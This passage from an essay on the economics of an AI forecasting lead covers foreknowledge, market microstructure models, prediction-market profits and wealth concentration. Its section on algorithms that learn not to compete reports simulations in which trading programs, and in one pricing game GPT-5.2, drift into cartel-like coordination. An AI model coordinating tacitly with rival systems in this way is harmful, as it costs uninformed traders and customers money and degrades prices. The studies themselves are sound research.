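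The ForecastBench results give a rough idea of the advantage from a few months' lead. The best models there improved by 0.015 Brier points between October 2024 and October 2025, or about 0.0075 every six months at that rate. If market prices reflected exactly what a six-month-old model could work out, the newest model's estimate would typically differ from the price by about 9 cents on a one-dollar contract, since the square of 0.087 is about 0.0075. Real prices also reflect what people know, so the difference would probably be smaller in busy markets.

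How long a lead lasts depends partly on how much forecasting can still improve. If forecasting has a low ceiling, the leader will soon reach it and everyone else will catch up, which might take less than a year at the gaps seen in 2026. If the ceiling is high, the leader could stay ahead for as long as it improved as fast as its rivals. A ten-year lead would require something that rivals couldn't copy or buy in that time, such as far more computing power or a government licence that kept them out.

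## Whether trading on better forecasts helps anyone else

The holder of a better forecast makes money by buying before a price rises or selling before it falls. Other people benefit mainly if the price then changes early enough for them to change what they do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that they may not benefit at all, even from a perfect forecast.

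Hirshleifer used *foreknowledge* to mean knowing early what everyone will eventually learn anyway, such as next year's weather. He contrasted it with discovery, which means finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether a certain alloy is possible. Forecasts of elections, harvests and wars are foreknowledge.

### Corn and foreknowledge

Hirshleifer imagines a community in which corn is the only good and everyone is alike. Each person has 100 units of corn this year. Next year each will have 200 units if the harvest is good (probability 0.6) or 80 units if it is poor (probability 0.4). They can't store corn or plant more of it, but they can trade claims on next year's corn. A good-year claim delivers one unit only if the harvest is good, and a poor-year claim delivers one unit only if it is poor.

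Satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the amount of corn, so 10% more corn always adds the same amount. Each person's expected utility is therefore

ln 100 + 0.6 × ln 200 + 0.4 × ln 80 = 9.537

Because everyone is alike, prices settle where nobody wants to trade. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of this year's corn and a poor-year claim costs 0.5. (The poor-year claim costs more, although it is less likely to pay, because corn will be scarce when it does.)

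Now suppose one person learns for certain that the harvest will be good. Her 80 poor-year claims are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so she sells them for 40 units of corn and buys 133 more good-year claims. She can do better still by speculating, which means putting everything she owns, worth 200 units, into 667 good-year claims and then announcing the news. Their price rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and she sells half of them to eat more this year. If the news had been of a poor harvest, she would have bought poor-year claims instead.

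If everyone gets the news at the same time, the price of a good-year claim immediately rises to 0.5 and a poor-year claim becomes worthless. Everyone owns the same things and wants to trade in the same direction, so no one trades.

| Who has the news before trading | Corn this year and next if the harvest is good | Corn this year and next if it is poor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 and 200 | 100 and 80 | 9.537 |
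| Everybody | 100 and 200 | 100 and 80 | 9.537 |
| One person, who rearranges her own claims | 100 and 333 | 100 and 200 | 10.210 |
| One person, who also speculates | 167 and 333 | 250 and 200 | 10.883 |

With these tastes, rearranging her claims is worth as much to her as having 40% more corn in both years whatever the harvest, and speculating is worth as much as having 96% more. Her entire gain comes from her neighbours, because the news hasn't produced any corn. She would pay a lot to get the news early, but the community as a whole should pay nothing for it. Hirshleifer compares the waste to mining gold for use as money, since a smaller stock of gold would serve just as well at lower prices.

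### When people can act on the news

News can help everyone if people can change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's second version, each person can give up one unit of corn this year to grow 2.5 more units next year, but must choose a crop that grows only in good years or one that grows only in poor years. Without any news, everyone plants the poor-year crop, because a claim to 2.5 units in a poor year is worth 1.25 units, while a claim to 2.5 units in a good year is worth only 0.75. If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, they all switch crops and end up with 202.5 units next year instead of 200.

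If only one person knows in advance, she still plants the poor-year crop. She is certain it will fail, but she can sell her claims to it at the old price, so she gets rich without growing any more corn than before. On Hirshleifer's figures, private foreknowledge raises her expected utility by about 0.673, roughly 90 times the 0.0075 or so by which public foreknowledge would raise everyone's. People therefore have far too much reason to look for secret news and hardly any reason to pay for public news.

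Hirshleifer assumes that one person's trades are too small to move the price. A large fund's trades would move it, and farmers who saw the price of good-year claims rising might switch crops. An informed trader also does better to keep the news secret until she has finished buying, and then has a reason to announce it, as the switchgrass investor did. Trading for profit therefore spreads foreknowledge, but sometimes too late for anyone to plant a different crop.

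The profit from trading on news may have little to do with how useful the news is. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop people from copying it. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could have speculated instead, since he knew before anyone else that land suitable for cotton was about to become more valuable. But a much less useful invention might have changed prices just as much. A small change in locomotives could lead a railway to choose a different route, making some landowners rich and ruining others. An AI company about to release a model that will disrupt an industry could also trade on what it knows, and its profits would be an equally poor measure of the model's value.

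Competition between forecasters can add to the waste. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win expects to make $90 from betting, which is too little to pay for the race. Two such owners would be willing to split the cost, although at least one of them is wrong. Funds that each believe they have the best model could also spend more on forecasting than the forecasts are worth to society.

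Fox and colleagues think the usual problem is too little information. A trader with limited capital can't exploit everything she learns and often can't sell the rest, while companies and investors benefit from accurate prices without paying her. Hirshleifer also accepted that limited wealth and uninsurable risks restrict speculation. Neither limit would matter much to a fund with billions of dollars spread over thousands of separate bets, so Hirshleifer's worry about overspending on information applies better to a rich holder of advanced AI than to the analysts Fox and colleagues had in mind.

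### Risks that early news makes uninsurable

Early news can leave everyone worse off even when they all get it at the same time. Suppose one farmer has land on a hill and another in a valley. In a wet year the hill farm yields 150 bushels and the valley farm 50, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to split the total, each gets 100 bushels for certain.

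If a perfect weather forecast arrives before the farmers have agreed to share their crops, the one with the good news has no reason to agree. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of 150 or 50 bushels. With the logarithmic tastes of the corn example, this gamble is worth about as much as a certain 87 bushels, so each would give up as much as 13 bushels to delay the forecast until they had signed. Hirshleifer concludes that a community in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet.

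A forecast harms an insurance market only if it comes before people insure. Suppose insurers sell drought cover in March. A forecast in June wouldn't affect that market, but a reliable forecast in January would largely destroy it, because insurers would refuse to cover farms they expected to fail and farmers who expected rain wouldn't buy. People could insure earlier, but if forecasts reached five years ahead, they would have to buy cover more than five years before the harvest.

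A holder's trades can have the same effect without any announcement. Suppose a wheat farmer could lock in a price of $6 a bushel for her crop today. A holder foresees a huge harvest and sells wheat futures until the price falls to $4. If the farmer comes to the market after that, she can lock in only $4. The price has become more accurate, but she can no longer insure against the drop. Giving everyone the forecast would make the price fall sooner, so equal access has a drawback unrelated to fairness.

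She may also be able to plant something else. Hirshleifer says one must weigh such gains from better planning against the lost insurance. An earlier warning tends to increase both, because people have more time to change their plans but fewer of them have already insured.

### How much sooner the price changes

Fox and colleagues propose a test that can separate useful trading from the kind in the corn example. They ask how much later the price would have reflected the same fact without this kind of trading, a delay they call the trade's *counterfactual latency*. They also ask whether the prospect of profit leads people to produce information that wouldn't otherwise exist. The case for allowing a kind of trading is strongest when the delay would have been long and the prospect of profit produces new information.

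The delay matters because companies usually take many months over decisions about raising money, buying other companies or making investments. Correcting a share price a few days early is unlikely to affect them. Fox and colleagues looked at insider trading around 90 events in US enforcement releases from 2016 and measured the time from the insider's first trade to the public announcement. The median was 19 days and the longest was 101. Most of these insiders traded on takeovers that were about to become public anyway, so they did little for price accuracy. (Insiders who trade further ahead may be harder to catch, which would make the typical delay look shorter than it is.)

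Suppose a holder's AI reads an announcement that regulators have approved a drug and buys the company's shares a second before anyone else. Nobody will run a laboratory or invest in a factory differently because the price was right a second sooner. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which prices fully reflected such news in under 20 milliseconds. The AI has also produced no new information, so the trade fails both parts of the test.

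Suppose the holder of an advanced AI uses satellite pictures to work out what next week's official crop report will say. Since the report was coming anyway, the holder adds only a week's notice. That gives a grain ship time to change its destination or a miller time to put off a purchase, but it is useless to a tractor company deciding whether to build a plant. In Cicero's story of the merchant who reaches Rhodes during a famine, knowing that other grain ships are on their way, hungry people could have eaten more while they waited if his news had lowered the price a few days early. A week's notice is therefore worth something in a grain market but very little in the stock market.

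A holder forecasts a copper shortage five years ahead and buys copper-mining shares and long-dated copper contracts. Mines take years to open, so a higher price now can lead companies to start digging in time. No one else may have made the forecast, and Fox and colleagues' argument for letting analysts profit applies almost in full.

But the delay also depends on how soon others could have made the same forecast. If rival systems will be able to predict the copper shortage in six months, the holder's trades make the price reflect it at most six months sooner, even though the shortage is five years away. A longer forecasting lead therefore makes trading on distant events more useful to others and more profitable for the holder.

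A holder may also prefer short-term forecasts to long-term ones that would do more good. If it pays 50 cents for a contract worth 64 cents and waits five years for the money, it earns about 5% a year. If it can make 1% a week on one-week forecasts and reinvest the profits, it earns 68% a year. It would probably put its money into the short-term forecasts first and turn to longer ones once its own trades had used up the easy profits. Publishing a long-term forecast after buying could shorten the wait, if people believed it.

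### One holder or ten

When several holders of the same forecast compete, prices become more accurate and other traders lose less, as in Fishman and Hagerty's model. The standard demonstration uses the one-period version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which a dealer again sees only the total of all orders and sets a price at which he expects to break even.

Suppose people expect a share to be worth $100, give or take $10, and uninformed traders' orders add up to a random total of about 1,000 shares in one direction or the other. (Both figures are standard deviations.) A single holder knows that the share is really worth $110. If each share she buys raises the price by *λ* dollars, her expected profit from buying *x* shares is

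(10 − *λx*) × *x*

This is largest when *λx* is $5. She therefore stops when she has pushed the price halfway to the true value.

With ten holders, each one worries about raising the price she pays herself, but not about raising it for the other nine. Each pushes the price up by about 91 cents, which takes it to $109.09 on average. In general, when *N* traders all know the true value, prices reveal this share of their private information:

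*N* / (*N* + 1)

Their total profit is proportional to

√*N* / (*N* + 1)

The second formula also depends on how much the dealer moves the price for each order. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) derives this amount for several traders who know the same thing. The table gives the results for this share.

| | One holder | Ten competing holders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares they buy in total | 1,000 | 3,162 |
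| Average price | $105 | $109.09 |
| Private information that the price reveals | 50% | 91% |
| Combined profit | $5,000 | $2,875 |
| Profit for each holder | $5,000 | $287 |
| Price change caused by an order for 1,000 shares | $5.00 | $2.87 |

Since the dealer breaks even on average, the holders' profits come from uninformed traders, who lose over 40% less when there are ten holders than when there is one. Their trades also move the price less. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) shows that, with a single informed trader, the usual formula describes the model's only possible outcome.

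The arithmetic supports having many holders, but only on the assumption that they already exist. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's problem, ten firms that each expect to make $287 may not all pay to build a system that a single firm would build if it expected to make $5,000.

The formula also measures only how much of the holders' information gets into the price, not how good that information is. If ten funds rent the same AI model, they will push the price towards its forecast faster than one fund would, even when the forecast is wrong. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the argument that a market can be more accurate than the people in it assumes their errors are independent.

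### What prices would still reveal

A price can become more useful to people with weak forecasting tools while becoming less informative to experts. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies a market where everyone can read the same public records, but some investors have AI that can extract more information from them. Each investor also has some private information, such as learning on a visit to a supplier that orders are unusually strong.

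Better AI makes investors rely less on these clues. Suppose an investor's estimate of a share's value is uncertain by $10, and her clue has a typical error of $10 as well. She should move her estimate halfway towards the clue. If AI has already narrowed her uncertainty to $5 by analysing public reports, she should move only a fifth of the way. In Shimao's basic model, the amount by which she changes her holding for each unit of change in the clue is

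*β* / (*γv*)

Here *β* is the weight she gives the clue, *γ* is how much she dislikes risk and *v* is the uncertainty that remains about the payoff. AI also lowers *v*, which encourages her to trade more. Shimao proves that the fall in *β* outweighs the fall in *v* when the AI first arrives, provided that the clue concerns whatever determines the payoff. The price then reflects less of what investors have found out for themselves.

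At the same time, the price begins to reflect the AI's analysis, which is valuable to people who couldn't have done it. Shimao calculates that as advanced AI spreads, prices reveal about 13% less beyond what advanced analysis of public data would yield, but less capable observers learn about 36% more from them. Both figures come from a mathematical model, not from real market data.

Shimao also let neural networks learn to forecast and trade in a simulated market. As more investors adopted the stronger network, the price became 12.4% more helpful for forecasting dividends to an outside observer with limited tools, but 6.8% less helpful to an advanced observer. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44%, because the price already contained much of what an investor would have learned from the upgrade. These figures are averages over three training runs. Investors who kept their old networks and retrained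 them on the new prices caused much of the further loss of private information.

The evidence from real data is less direct. Shimao built a simple and a more powerful statistical model to predict US companies' quarterly earnings, then gave both models the share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return. Across 58,807 company-quarters, adding this information reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the powerful model's by 0.14%. This fits the idea that prices help people with weak tools more, though both improvements are tiny. The test doesn't show that the spread of AI has changed the information in prices, because it compares two models rather than markets with more and less AI.

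In another test, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous financial data on 50 company-quarters, plus an invented private estimate of the company's next earnings. When the data included past share returns, the newer model moved its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate. The theory predicts this, but the models were forecasting, not trading.

Each investor in Shimao's model is too small to move the price, so the results describe many people adopting AI, not a single dominant holder. The investors also get their clues for free. If clues cost money, some investors would probably stop visiting suppliers, as analysts stop doing research in Fishman and Hagerty's model, and the price would reflect less private information than Shimao calculates.

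Traders can also learn from each other's orders, but only if they can work out what those orders mean. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this in 1,772 small prediction markets. In each market, three agents received clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, and then traded. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the typical market ended with the probability of the right answer close to 100%. In a harder kind, that probability was 73%, and in the hardest, where agents had to reason about what others knew about what others knew, it was 50%, no better than chance.

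Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest, though more of their failed markets ended near 50% instead of being confidently wrong. Today's models may do better still. More capable agents earned more, but agents earned less when the group's average capability was higher. This resembles Shimao's finding that upgrades lose value as others adopt them.

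The studies of real markets that Galanis reviews mostly find that computerised trading has improved liquidity and helped prices reflect news. One of them, from 2018, found that it can also discourage people from gathering information, so that prices reflect companies' underlying value less fully. This finding lends some support to Shimao's concern, though the trading programs in those studies were mostly built for speed.

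### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Ten holders produce accurate prices only if they compete. If they all held back, they could share the profit a single holder would make. In the example above, they would buy 1,000 shares between them instead of 3,162, and the price would stop at $105. Firms that agreed to do this would risk prosecution, but trading programs may learn to do it without an agreement.

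Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found this in simulations using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that have worked well. In the main experiments, two programs that were both given an asset's true value traded it repeatedly, alongside a dealer, random traders, and investors who ignored news and bought more when the price was low. The programs could not communicate, and their only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value.

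Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. That took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. The programs regularly learned to trade less than competing traders would, and made larger profits. The more they restricted their trading, the less accurate prices became and the less liquid the market was.

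The programs reached this outcome in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the price showed fairly clearly whether someone had traded hard in the previous round. The programs learned to trade gently after moderate price moves and hard after large ones. A program that traded hard when the others were trading gently therefore set off a burst of competition that cut everyone's profits, much as a price war punishes a cartel member who cheats.

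When random trading was heavy, the programs held back because of a mistake in how they learned. If a large order lost a lot of money through bad luck, a program then avoided large orders, so it never corrected its low estimate of what they paid on average. Good luck didn't cause the opposite mistake, because a program keeps repeating an order that has paid well until its estimate comes back down. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the profits it produces are just as real. Both kinds of holding back were worse when there were fewer informed traders, which is another reason to worry about a market with only a few holders.

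Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This objection to the word is reasonable and matters for prosecution, but an uninformed trader loses the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

The high profits may not last. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained similar programs in a version of Kyle's market and found that they moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would do. The researchers then copied the market mid-run and forced one program to trade harder for a single round. The other program didn't respond, and the one that traded harder made an extra profit equal to 23% of what a trader would normally earn in a round of competition. So the arrangement lasted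 only because the programs hadn't found a better strategy. The shift toward cartel trading disappeared when the programs also learned from what their other possible orders would have earned.

This confirms the learning mistake more than it tests the threat of punishment, because Tran and Yu's market has no large group of investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues say the threat can't work without one. But it suggests that holders with better AI would be less likely to hold back by accident, since a fund whose system learned properly would trade harder and take its rivals' profits. Tran and Yu also gave the trading task to GPT-5.5, a language model with no training in that market, and it traded at close to the competitive level.

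Language models don't always compete so hard. In a separate game where two firms set prices for their customers, Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut almost exactly, though nobody had told it to punish rivals. In two of its eight sessions, prices ended up close to those of a cartel.

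## Whether the profits would concentrate wealth

A trader who knows the odds slightly better than the market does can become very rich if she can keep raising her stakes. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if some event happens, and the true chance is 54%. She expects to make 4 cents on each contract, or 8% of her stake. If she stakes very little, her wealth grows slowly, and if she stakes everything, one loss ruins her. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. When the price is *q* and the true chance is *p*, it is this share of her wealth:

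(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Here that comes to 8%. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1.08 and each loss by 0.92, so after 1,000 independent bets, of which she would typically win 540, her wealth has grown by a factor of

1.08<sup>540</sup> × 0.92<sup>460</sup> ≈ 25

Luck still matters a lot. She has about one chance in ten of finishing with less than she started with, and about one in six of multiplying her money more than 300 times.

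Now suppose she can spend only $5,000 on each bet before her own buying raises the price enough to remove the profit. That buys 10,000 contracts, so she expects to make $400 a bet however rich she is, or about $400,000 from 1,000 bets. This would transform the life of someone with $60,000 but add only 0.04% to the wealth of someone with $1 billion. The limit on how much money a strategy can use profitably is called its *capacity*, and it largely determines whether better forecasts make the rich much richer.

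How much a trader can earn from better predictions depends on how much other people trade. In Kyle's model, the only trader who knew what the share was worth made $5,000 no matter how much money she had. She would have made twice as much if uninformed traders had traded twice as much.

She also has to know how good her forecasts are. If the true chance is 52% but she believes it is 54%, she will keep staking 8%, which is twice what she should. After 1,000 bets she would typically have no more than she started with, even though every bet was in her favour. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models and found that Kelly's rule did very badly for this kind of reason. Staking in proportion to the gap between forecast and price worked better, with a return of 29% on the money staked using Claude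 Fable 5's forecasts and 27% using GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simulation assumed that the bets didn't move prices.

Gu and colleagues also let Gemini 3 trade real money on Kalshi for 26 days, which turned $200 into about $361. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The test shows the method can make money after fees and spreads, but a $200 account is much too small to reach a capacity limit.

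### Two traders who reached the limit

The founder who told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi seems to have run into a limit on his profits. Multiplying his money by the same factor over the next seven months would have brought him more than $100 billion. He said he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy profits and people with similar systems had started competing for the rest. Alexander says that even a good forecaster can put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced contract before the price corrects.

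The founder's story doesn't require astonishing accuracy. With the 4-cent advantage and $5,000 limit of the example, a bettor would typically need about 2,300 bets to turn $35 into $62,500, the point at which 8% of her wealth reaches the limit. She would need about 4,800 more to get to $2 million. That is roughly 240 bets a week, and Alexander says an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. At the same pace, the following seven months would bring in less than $3 million. (Finding 240 suitable contracts every week whose outcomes don't depend on each other might be the hardest part.)

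FutureSearch, another forecasting company, told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio meant not to rise and fall with the market. He believes the claim but grants that the result could be luck. If the returns held up for several years, they would matter more than the Kalshi story, because the stock market can absorb far more money.

Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, hit a much higher limit. Its Medallion fund looks for patterns in data that predict price changes. *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that Medallion returned an average of almost 40% a year after fees between 1988 and 2023. Simons thought the fund's methods would stop working if it got too big. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and paid out the profits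 every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

A 40% return on $10 billion is $4 billion a year. If Medallion could have reinvested everything at that rate, $10 billion would have become more than $240 trillion after 30 years. Instead, the fund made Simons and up to three colleagues billionaires and presumably made many of the firm's 300 or so employees rich. In 2020 it gained 76% while Renaissance's funds for outside investors had double-digit losses, which suggests that the firm either couldn't extend Medallion's success to larger sums or didn't try to.

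Medallion also shows that a trading advantage can last for decades even when rivals try hard to copy it. But it is one fund out of thousands, and people single it out because it did so well. In Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell and other interviewees couldn't name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long.

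### Who wins on Polymarket

The prediction market Polymarket makes its trades public, so researchers can work out what each account won or lost. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) did this for 588 million trades worth $67 billion in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. People often misquote this as the top 1% of all users. Chepkova (2026) reports in *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading* that 69% of 2.4 million accounts lost money, so the top 1% of the rest is about 7,400 accounts, or 0.3% of the total.

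The data come from Polymarket's public records between November 2022 and March 2026, matched with each market's outcome. As *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out, one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. If the big winners tend to spread their trades over many accounts, profits are even more concentrated among people than among accounts.

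Akey and colleagues think the winners did well largely because they posted offers at a stated price and waited for someone to accept, while losers tended to take whatever price was available. Posting offers doesn't guarantee a profit, because the biggest losers did it too, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), which summarises an interview with three of the researchers. The researchers doubt that insider trading explains the largest winners' profits. Traders who did well one month were modestly more likely to do well the next, but they warn that this may reflect which traders appear in the data rather than skill.

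Large profits would be concentrated even if no trader had any skill, because a few accounts put up most of the money. The top 1% of accounts provide 79.2% of the money at risk on Polymarket, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). To test for luck, researchers at London Business School and Yale took traders' past records and randomly changed whether they had bought or sold, repeating this 10,000 times. By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners, but only 12% of the top earners were, according to crypto.news.

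Profiting from prediction markets may not depend mainly on accurate forecasting. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study of 222 million trades by Joshua Della Vedova. Ordinary traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The difference came from the prices they paid. Someone who pays 85 cents for a contract worth $1 if correct has to be right 85% of the time to break even, while someone who pays 45 cents can be wrong more often than right and still make money. On average, automated traders bought more than eight days before the result, and ordinary traders about three days before.

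Some of the profit requires no forecast. If one contract pays a dollar when an event happens and another pays a dollar when it doesn't, anyone who can buy the pair for 97 cents is certain to make 3 cents. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* cites an estimate that traders made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year by exploiting inconsistent prices. The Polymarket figures therefore show how unequal trading profits can be, but they are weak evidence of how much a forecasting lead would add.

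The sums are also small. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that the busiest 5% of Polymarket accounts had made $131 million in all since early 2025, about 3% of what Medallion makes in a year. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that on Kalshi's election markets, the 0.2% of users who traded most did 78.7% of the trading by value but made only 1.5 cents per dollar traded. Users who traded just once lost 56 cents per dollar. If a holder took all the money people lose on these sites, many small bettors would be worse off, but the distribution of the world's wealth would hardly change.

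### Other ways to earn from forecasts

A holder can also sell its forecasts. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 for a forecast of whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. At that price, a company would have to sell 500 million forecasts a year to take in as much as Medallion earns.

Selling a forecast to other traders is awkward because it earns less as more traders have it. In the 1980s, the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer found that a seller can sometimes earn more by adding a different random error to each customer's copy, which makes the forecast less accurate but also harder to infer from the market price. The seller can also keep the forecast private and sell shares in a fund that trades on it, which lets the seller control the total amount traded. Either way, customers get less information than the seller has.

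Forecasts are easier to sell to people who don't trade on them, because their use of a forecast doesn't make it less valuable to anyone else. Competition limits the profits from these customers, and Alexander expects ChatGPT and Claude to be among the competitors.

Managing other people's money helps a holder most when it has good forecasts but little capital. The founder with $35 could have skipped his first few thousand bets if someone had lent him $60,000. Once a fund has all the money its strategy can use, each dollar from an outsider replaces one from the owners. Simons decided he was better off without outside investors in Medallion, even though the fund charged them 5% of assets and 44% of profits a year.

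The fourth source of income is the holder's own long-term investment. OpenAI once expected to make money in roughly this way. In 2019 Sam Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos that the company had no revenue and no idea how it would get any. He said it had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return, and that he was serious about this.

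Such a system might well recommend something other than trading. A holder that knew where electricity would be scarce in 2035 could build power stations there, and could spend far more on them than on any prediction-market contract. At that scale, even a small advantage is worth a lot. A $1 trillion fund that earned an extra percentage point a year would gain $10 billion, compared with the $4 billion Medallion makes from a 40% return.

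Some evidence suggests that AI can help with large investments as well as small ones. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) tested AI-generated trading signals on past data and found that they worked about as well for large companies as for small ones, so a fund might be able to use them to invest a lot of money. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), an AI searched the web for news about large US companies and scored their shares. The 20 shares it scored highest rose about 50% between April 2025 and January 2026, while an index of large companies rose about 26%. But nine months is a short time, and two or three big winners can account for most of the result in a portfolio of 20 shares weighted by company size.

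Investors who bet on a long-term forecast may run out of money before it comes true. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the fund Situational Awareness in 2024 on the forecast that AI could plausibly do most of what people can by about 2027. People, not an AI, chose its investments. They bought shares in companies that make chips or supply data centres and power, and bet against software companies that AI might displace. The fund grew to $45 billion, partly with borrowed money. In 2026 many AI-related shares fell by 30% or more in two weeks. The fund's lenders asked for more collateral, and it had to sell all its publicly traded shares to Citadel at a discount. The fund's reported assets fell to about $10 billion within weeks, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026).

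The fund was still well up for the year and kept its stake in Anthropic, which it had not bought with borrowed money. Its forecast may also turn out to be right. A holder with better forecasts could better judge how much it could safely borrow. To avoid the problem completely, though, it would have to borrow nothing, and its wealth would then grow more slowly.

### Whether better-informed investors pull away

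People with more money earn higher returns, and did so before anyone used AI to invest. Andreas Fagereng and co-authors showed this in 2020 using twelve years of Norwegian tax records. Greater risk-taking by the rich explains only part of the difference, because returns also varied within narrow classes of investment, and the same people tended to stay ahead year after year. The researchers attribute part of this to lasting differences in financial knowledge. Such differences compound, so someone who earns 8% a year for 30 years ends up with more than twice as much as someone with the same starting amount who earns 5%.

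Better information technology can widen the wealth gap even if everyone gets it. Marcin Kacperczyk, Jaromir Nosal and Luminita Stevens reached this conclusion in 2019 with a model in which some investors can process more information than others. When the technology improves, the sophisticated investors buy more of the risky assets they now understand better. The others, who know they are at a disadvantage, move into safer assets that pay less. In this model, the less sophisticated investors lose both by trading against people who are better informed and by missing the returns on the investments they avoid.

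Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT came out. Everyone could use it, but the benefits went mainly to investors who already had an advantage. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how returns changed after ChatGPT's release at hedge funds that adopted such tools and at those that didn't. The adopters earned 2 to 4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, while other kinds of funds gained nothing from adopting. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found no significant benefit for smaller and younger hedge funds, and warned that AI might widen the gaps between investors.

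The advantage seems to shrink as more people adopt the technology, though. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) covers a longer period, starting in the early 2010s. Hedge funds that used AI did better than others at first, but their lead declined, even among early adopters. According to the paper's 2025 draft, it had mostly disappeared. This is roughly what one would expect if competition between well-informed traders reduces their combined profit. Both studies can be right, since generative AI was new in 2022 and the advantage Sheng and colleagues found may fade too.

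Cheap models have done less to help ordinary savers. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't show AI trading to be profitable in general. One study in the review tracked portfolios that language models recommended for households and found no significant gain after adjusting for the kinds of shares the models picked. They preferred large, fast-growing companies that were often in the news.

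Professional investors say that the model is only a small part of what a fund needs. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn, who runs a $30 billion business at Jupiter Asset Management, said that his team had collected live data for 20 years and that some of it could not be bought. Alentorn has an interest in telling clients this, but it fits the finding that small funds gain little from AI. Trading firms also have to share their profits with the people who build their systems, which spreads the money a little further, but not to anyone poor. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* puts first-year pay for people with doctorates in machine learning at $450,000 to $650,000.

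Index funds protect savers better than chatbots do. An index fund owns a small piece of every company on a list and trades very little, so it seldom deals with anyone who knows more. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that stock pickers must, on average and before costs, earn the same return as people who own the whole market. If the AI's holder beats the market by picking shares, other stock pickers must together do worse by the same amount. Someone who buys an index fund and keeps it for 30 years loses almost nothing to the holder's trades.

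This protection does nothing for a farmer who sells wheat futures, and an index fund can't buy shares in a company that hasn't yet sold them to the public. If a holder buys shares early and the company then goes public at a high price, savers with index funds miss the rise, even though they lost no trades.

How unequal wealth becomes also depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose a holder owns 0.1% of the world's wealth and reinvests everything at 15% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows at 5%. After ten years, the holder would own about 0.25%. Reaching 10% would take just over 50 years, and limited capacity would probably reduce its returns long before then. A lead of a year or two could make the holder's owners extremely rich but would hardly change the holder's share of the world's wealth.

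### Trading profits and the value of AI companies

A successful AI company has so far been worth much more than any known trading operation. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a trading business would have to make about $100 billion a year indefinitely, or 25 times as much as Medallion, to match Anthropic's value of close to $1 trillion. Simons had perhaps the best trading record in history and was worth $31.8 billion when he died, which made him the 49th-richest person in the world.

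The comparison isn't entirely fair to trading, because Simons had no forecasts of the kind the scenario supposes. A company's value also depends on the profits people expect it to make, which may never arrive. Some of those profits could come from forecasting. But a holder would find it hard to make $100 billion a year from short-term trading, since other traders would have to lose that much every year and keep trading.

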